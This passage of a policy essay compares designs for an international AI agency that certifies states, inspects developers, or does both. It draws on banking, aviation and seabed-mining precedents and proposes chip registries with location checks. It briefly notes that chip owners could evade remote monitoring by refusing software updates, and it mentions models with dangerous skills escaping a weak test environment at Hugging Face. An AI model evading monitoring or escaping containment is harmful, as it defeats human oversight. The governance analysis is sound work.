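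The need to check the chips themselves still favours direct oversight. Scher and colleagues warn that if inspectors do not know where the chips are, an owner could defeat a remote check by refusing to update the chips' software. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) found that many of the ideal tools were not yet feasible but that physical inspections could often replace them. A state that admits inspectors therefore does not have to wait for better chips.

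None of this reliably shows whether a model is dangerous. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, current techniques for understanding the inner workings of frontier models are inadequate for proving anything about them to another party. A network monitor might have registered unusual traffic during the July attack, but a chip counter would have shown a company using its chips normally.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) rates possible methods partly by their chance of quickly catching a major government that is determined to cheat. It also considers false alarms, which could cause a lot of trouble. If an agency monitored 500 data centres, and each had a 1% chance of setting off a false alarm in any week, there would be about 260 false alarms a year. If the system also caught two real breaches that year, fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be genuine.

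No government would impose trade sanctions because of such an alarm. An agency with inspectors could send one to check the next day, whereas an agency that certified states would have to ask the national regulator, which might be the body it suspected.

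## Designs that combine state certification with direct oversight

An agency that certified states could also send its own inspectors to a data centre when an alarm went off, without waiting for the national regulator. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Haydn Belfield describes the difference between certifying jurisdictions and monitoring companies as "not binary but more of a spectrum". Four arrangements along that spectrum would divide the work as follows.

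| Arrangement | Whom the agency examines | Who decides about a developer | Who decides about a state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring as a service | All states, and developers in states that ask for it | The state | The agency |
| Certificates tied to chips | National regimes and the largest data centres | The national regulator | The agency, on compliance; chip-exporting states, on deliveries |
| Division by size | The largest developers, and national regulators' work on the rest | The agency for the largest, national regulators for the others | The agency, which can take over a developer from a weak regulator |
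| Sponsorship | Each developer that applies | The agency, once a state has sponsored the developer | International judges, if the sponsor neglects its duties |

### Company monitoring as a service

Trager and colleagues designed their agency to certify states, but it could also offer "direct firm-monitoring capacity as a service to states that want it". They think this would let developing countries take part cheaply, since many states would share one team of specialists.

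A government would first agree with the agency on which tasks to hand over. It might ask the agency's inspectors to test models and read data-centre logs, while its own officials kept issuing licences and fines. Suppose the inspectors find an unlicensed training run and report it to the ministry, which does nothing. When the agency's auditors next review the state's certificate, they can ask the inspectors about the case, so they don't have to rely on the ministry's files.

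But the auditors would also be judging their colleagues' work. If the inspectors had overlooked the training run, the agency would have to admit its own mistake to refuse the certificate. The state could reasonably object to losing its export markets over a run that the agency's own inspectors had missed.

In aviation, ICAO audits states, while the Pacific Aviation Safety Office, an intergovernmental body in Vanuatu, supplies inspectors to island states too small to employ enough of their own. An AI agency could likewise certify states and leave the monitoring to a regional body or another certified country's regulator.

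The service would help governments that lack engineers. But a government that wanted to shield its leading developer would not request it, so the agency would still have no inspectors in the places that most worry rival states.

### Belfield's agency and the chips it controls

Belfield's International AI Agency would write safety standards, monitor compliance with them and promote research and wider access to AI. The IAEA similarly inspects countries and helps them use nuclear technology. A state with no frontier developer might join the AI agency mainly for help with research and access.

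The agency would grow out of work that governments were already doing in 2024, in five phases:

1. National AI safety institutes test a new generation of frontier models.
2. The institutes form a network that shares data and runs joint tests.
3. Governments agree on common safeguards at AI summits, for example on how much risk should oblige a developer to act.
4. The agency starts to monitor compliance. It compares what companies publish with the rules and with independent findings, and tries out remote monitoring of chips.
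5. The agency tries out audits and inspections of the largest data centres.

In the last phase, inspectors might choose chips or racks at random and check that nobody has tampered with the remote monitoring. They would not need to see the AI model. Belfield treats full inspections as a distant goal and points out that the IAEA adopted its template for inspection agreements thirteen years after its founding. By December 2026 the institutes had tested many frontier models and formed their network, but no international body monitored developers' compliance.

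A second treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, would give states a reason to cooperate. Belfield based it on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members may export nuclear material to a country without nuclear weapons only if IAEA safeguards cover the material. Members of the chip agreement would not sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to a state unless the agency had found that state's regime compliant.

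This treaty has four phases of its own. It would begin with a registry that gives every advanced chip an identity number. Belfield thinks reports from six companies would be enough to start the registry: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Sellers would then keep a record of each chip's owners, and auditors would make random checks. If a chip disappeared, its last recorded holder would be responsible.

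Next, members would require security features on the chips. One feature checks a chip's location by timing its reply to a coded message. A signal travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so the reply from a chip that had moved 8,000 kilometres farther away would arrive at least 80 milliseconds late. Members would withhold chips from states outside the agency only in the final phase.

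Withholding chips would hurt a country because a stockpile would not protect it for long. New generations soon make old chips uncompetitive, so a developer that wants to stay at the frontier has to keep buying. The sanction also needs few participants, since Belfield locates the supply chain's near-monopolies in the US, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. The import ban that Trager and colleagues propose would need many more governments to give up products their own citizens use.

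Belfield assumes that frontier training will keep needing enormous, expensive data centres, and concedes that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would make the plan much less attractive. Belfield also expects the agency to begin with US allies and without China, in which case it would not inspect the developers that most worry the US government. Export controls were already keeping advanced chips from China when Belfield wrote, and the agreement would at least give China a way to regain access to them.

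An agency that both certifies states and inspects developers would need a rule for conflicting results. Suppose a country has a competent regulator, but one of its data centres fails an inspection. If the country loses its certificate, every other developer there loses access to new chips because of one operator, but if nothing happens to the certificate, the inspection may have no consequences. The agency could give the regulator a deadline, say 60 days, to deal with the operator, and review the country's certificate only if the regulator missed it.

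### Dividing developers by size

Euro-area governments have divided bank supervision in roughly this way since November 2014. The European Central Bank (ECB) directly supervises a little over 100 banking groups, which hold about four-fifths of the sector's assets. A bank normally comes under direct supervision if it has more than €30 billion in assets or is among the three most significant in its country. National authorities supervise some 2,000 smaller banks under the ECB's general oversight, and the ECB can take over the supervision of any of them.

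National officials also help supervise the largest banks. Each bank has a joint team of ECB and national supervisors, led by an ECB coordinator who generally comes from a different country than the bank. The team includes people who know the local law and language, and its leader has less reason to protect a national champion.

An AI agency could supervise every developer that trains above a high compute threshold and audit how states supervise the others. Belfield thinks international governance could concentrate on the five to ten biggest companies. If so, the agency would not have to be large, since supervising ten developers with a team of 12 each would take 120 people.

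Banks seldom grow suddenly, so the ECB can review its list of directly supervised banks once a year. A bank must usually stay below the thresholds for three years in a row before national supervisors resume direct supervision. But an AI developer could cross a threshold with a single training run, so the agency would have to know about the run before it started.

The advantage of this division over the other combinations is that it puts the strictest supervision where the most dangerous models are likely to be. Most developers of such models are American or Chinese, so the US and Chinese governments, which have the most power to refuse, would also have to give up the most. Euro-area leaders agreed to a single bank supervisor in June 2012, during a banking crisis, and in return their rescue fund could later put money directly into struggling banks. Nobody has offered the US or China a comparable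 bargain over AI.

Large states can also bargain over the threshold. Germany wanted to keep its local savings banks under national supervision, and the €30 billion threshold exempted nearly all of them from direct EU supervision. In an AI treaty, an American negotiator might accept direct supervision in principle but insist on a threshold that only next year's models would reach. The EU avoided that argument in its AI Act by making the European Commission responsible for providers of general-purpose models of every size.

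### A state that sponsors its company

Once a state has certified that it sponsors a deep-sea mining company, the company itself applies to the International Seabed Authority. The Authority's expert commission examines the company's finances, technical ability and plan of work. If the Authority's council approves, the company signs a contract and reports to the Authority every year.

The Authority enforces the contract, while the state must have suitable laws and apply them carefully. The company can take a dispute to a special chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea if the Authority refuses it a contract or breaks one.

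An AI developer in Montreal would find this design easier to use than the MIRI treaty. The developer could apply directly to the agency with a certificate from Ottawa, receive a licence with written terms, and appeal against a refusal. Canada would still have to admit inspectors and would be answerable if it failed to supervise the company properly.

Sponsorship could also cover a developer that operates in several countries. The law of the sea requires two sponsors when a company has the nationality of one member but is effectively controlled by another member or its nationals. But the Authority has accepted Nauru, a country of about 12,000 people, as the only sponsor of a subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm. If an AI agency were equally lenient, a developer whose researchers work in London could have a Pacific island state as its only sponsor.

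The US has shown how a powerful country can bypass the system. It never joined the law of the sea convention, and a 1980 US law allows it to license American companies to mine the international seabed. On 24 April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up those licences. Five days later The Metals Company's American subsidiary applied to mine an area of the Pacific that overlapped with one Nauru had sponsored.

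The Authority objected that nobody else may authorise such mining. It cannot stop an American official from issuing a permit, but the convention bars its members from recognising mineral rights that a company obtains outside the system. Those members could refuse to buy the metal, much as certified states would refuse AI from an uncertified state. Leaving would be even easier with AI, because the data centres are on American soil and the US would not need to claim any rights beyond its borders.

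### The positions of autumn 2026

OpenAI has moved a long way towards national control since 2023, when its leaders wanted an international authority that could inspect systems. Its *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published on 21 September 2026, asks the US to lead other countries in writing technical standards for frontier models. It focuses particularly on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors.

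The standards "would not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements", according to a passage that Constantin quotes in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* (2026). National governments would have the power over developers, since they "would decide whether and how to incorporate these standards" into their law.

The work would build on AI safety institutes in ten countries, including the UK, Japan, India and Kenya. It would run through the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and national industry bodies. This resembles the network and the shared safeguards in Belfield's plan. But Belfield's plan also includes auditing data centres and withholding chips, while OpenAI would let each government decide whether to enforce anything.

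OpenAI points to aviation and financial stability as fields where countries share technical standards while keeping their national authority. Both comparisons are incomplete, because ICAO audits whether countries apply its standards, and euro-area countries transferred authority over their largest banks.

One of the proposed standards would measure how much research AI systems do autonomously inside a company. Checking this would require access to the company, like the access METR's team has at Anthropic. Under OpenAI's wording, each government would decide whether anyone does the checking and, if so, who.

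OpenAI had sounded more ambitious a few months earlier. In June, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wanted an organisation that would let the world act together, "including slowing frontier development when needed", according to Gizmodo. In July, Altman suggested a US-led forum that would make AI available to "nations and companies that participate and follow the rules" (SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026)). The forum comes closer to a combined design than the September paper does, because its rules would have bound companies as well as states.

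OpenAI does support compulsory rules in the United States. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) commits the company to working with Congress on "mandatory, capability-based national AI safety regulation". The company's June blueprint for US policy would limit those rules, though. The US centre's role would be to evaluate the most capable models and recommend safeguards, "not to approve or block deployments" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*). A country that followed this blueprint could therefore pass an audit of its testing without having a regulator able to block a model's release.

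The governments' September call leaves open how verification would work. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), as published by the President of the Republic of Finland, asks UN members to explore a new body that could "set standards, enable verification, and convene states" once AI passes certain levels of capability. "Enable verification" is looser than "verify compliance", the phrase in Stanciuc's summary. An institution could enable verification by inspecting developers, auditing regulators, or even lending equipment to governments that check each other.

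The call is more definite about what companies must accept. It includes demands for compulsory testing before deployment and for independent evaluators with "sufficient access to assess risks", but doesn't specify who would appoint the evaluators. The signatories could support any of the four combinations without contradicting the text, which probably made it easier to sign.

However, they could not carry out Belfield's plan. Of the five places the chip agreement depends on, only the Netherlands was on the list at the launch. The US and China were missing. On 22 September, the day the Dutch government released the call, President Trump told the General Assembly that the US "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

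At the Security Council, Altman asked for common ways to measure capabilities and assess risks. Amodei proposed evaluation and verification systems that would let states assess frontier AI, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). It remains unclear whether states would assess only their own developers or each other's too.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were exploring an industry body modelled on the private organisation that oversees American brokers (The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026)). A federal agency supervises that organisation. If the US copied the whole arrangement, an international agency would audit the US government, which would supervise the industry body, which would examine its own members.

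A Paris declaration of 10 November comes closest to endorsing a design that combines the two, at least in spirit. It states that "no actor, be it a State, a company or an international organization" can manage all the risks alone (Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026)). This is a reason to share the work, but the declaration does not specify how to divide it.

### When two supervisors share a company

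Two supervisors can each assume that the other is watching. In February 2018 the US Treasury accused ABLV, one of Latvia's largest banks, of large-scale money laundering. Customers rushed to withdraw their money, and within two weeks the ECB declared that the bank was failing. The ECB had supervised ABLV directly since 2014, but only for financial soundness, while the Latvian regulator was responsible for checking the bank's defences against money laundering.

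The EU has since responded to a gap between two supervisors by creating another, an anti-money-laundering authority in Frankfurt, and defining its task more clearly. From 2028 it is due to supervise about 40 of the riskiest financial companies directly, while national authorities supervise the rest.

An AI agency might similarly assess whether a developer's models are dangerous, while the national regulator checks the developer's computer security. The attack on Hugging Face would have concerned both bodies, because models with dangerous skills escaped from an inadequate test environment. A treaty could reduce the risk by making each developer's lead supervisor responsible for every danger the standard covers, even when other bodies do some of the checks.

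Damage can also go uncompensated if the state is not liable and the company cannot pay. Nauru prompted the 2011 advisory opinion on seabed mining because it feared that an accident by a company it sponsored could cost more than Nauru could pay. The judges held that a sponsor is not liable for the company's damage if it has met its own obligations. The company must pay, but it may be a subsidiary with few assets. The judges recognised that some damage might not be covered and suggested a trust fund. A frontier developer could cause far more damage than a mining ship, so an AI treaty would need a larger fund or compulsory insurance.

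### Paying for two sets of checks

Belfield expects companies to resist giving a dozen authorities slightly different versions of the same information. They would object even more if conflicting rules forced them to repeat an expensive training run. A combined design could add the agency's demands to those of every national regulator.

The agency could afford the salaries needed to repeat every assessment. Suppose developers release 20 frontier models a year, and assessing each takes four specialists three months, or one person-year. Repeating the assessments would take another 20 person-years. Even at $1 million per person-year, that comes to $20 million a year, less than a tenth of the price of the chips for one large training run.

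Finding those specialists and enough time would be harder. If the agency started only after the national regulator had finished, each assessment would last six months instead of three. The two could work from the same file at the same time, as the ECB's joint teams do. Or the agency could repeat only four of the 20 assessments, chosen at random after the national regulators had decided, so that no regulator would know in advance which approvals the agency would check.

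### Strict with the weak

An agency with a combined design could easily end up inspecting data centres in weak states while only reviewing records in strong ones. Under the monitoring service, foreign engineers would enter data centres in countries that could not staff a regulator, while auditors in Washington would read the US regulator's files. The weaker countries would have invited the engineers, but perhaps only because they could not get a certificate otherwise.

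Belfield accepts that critics could accuse the chip agreement, like the Non-Proliferation Treaty, of creating an "unfair divide" between states that are allowed a dangerous capability and states that are not. Belfield names the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as large chip importers that might resent losing access. The Emirates' foreign minister signed the September call, which included a promise not to widen the gap between countries in access to AI. Refusing to supply chips would be a poor way to put pressure on the US, whose companies design most of them.

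In 2011 the judges held that rich and poor sponsoring states generally have the same duties under seabed law. Otherwise, companies would set up subsidiaries in countries with lighter duties, which the judges called sponsors "of convenience". But Nauru's very small government has to supervise an industrial operation about four kilometres underwater, and the US has no duties under the convention.

An AI agency could inspect data centres at the same rate everywhere, regardless of a state's certification. If members had 60 very large data centres and inspectors visited 12 a year at random, a country with 40 of them would receive an average of eight visits a year, and a country with one would receive a visit every five years. The leading states would therefore receive most of the inspections, in proportion to their computing power. If the US insisted on a right to refuse inspections on national-security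 grounds, as in its chemical weapons law, the agency could at least publish the number of visits each country had refused, and other members could consider that record when deciding whether to renew the US certificate.
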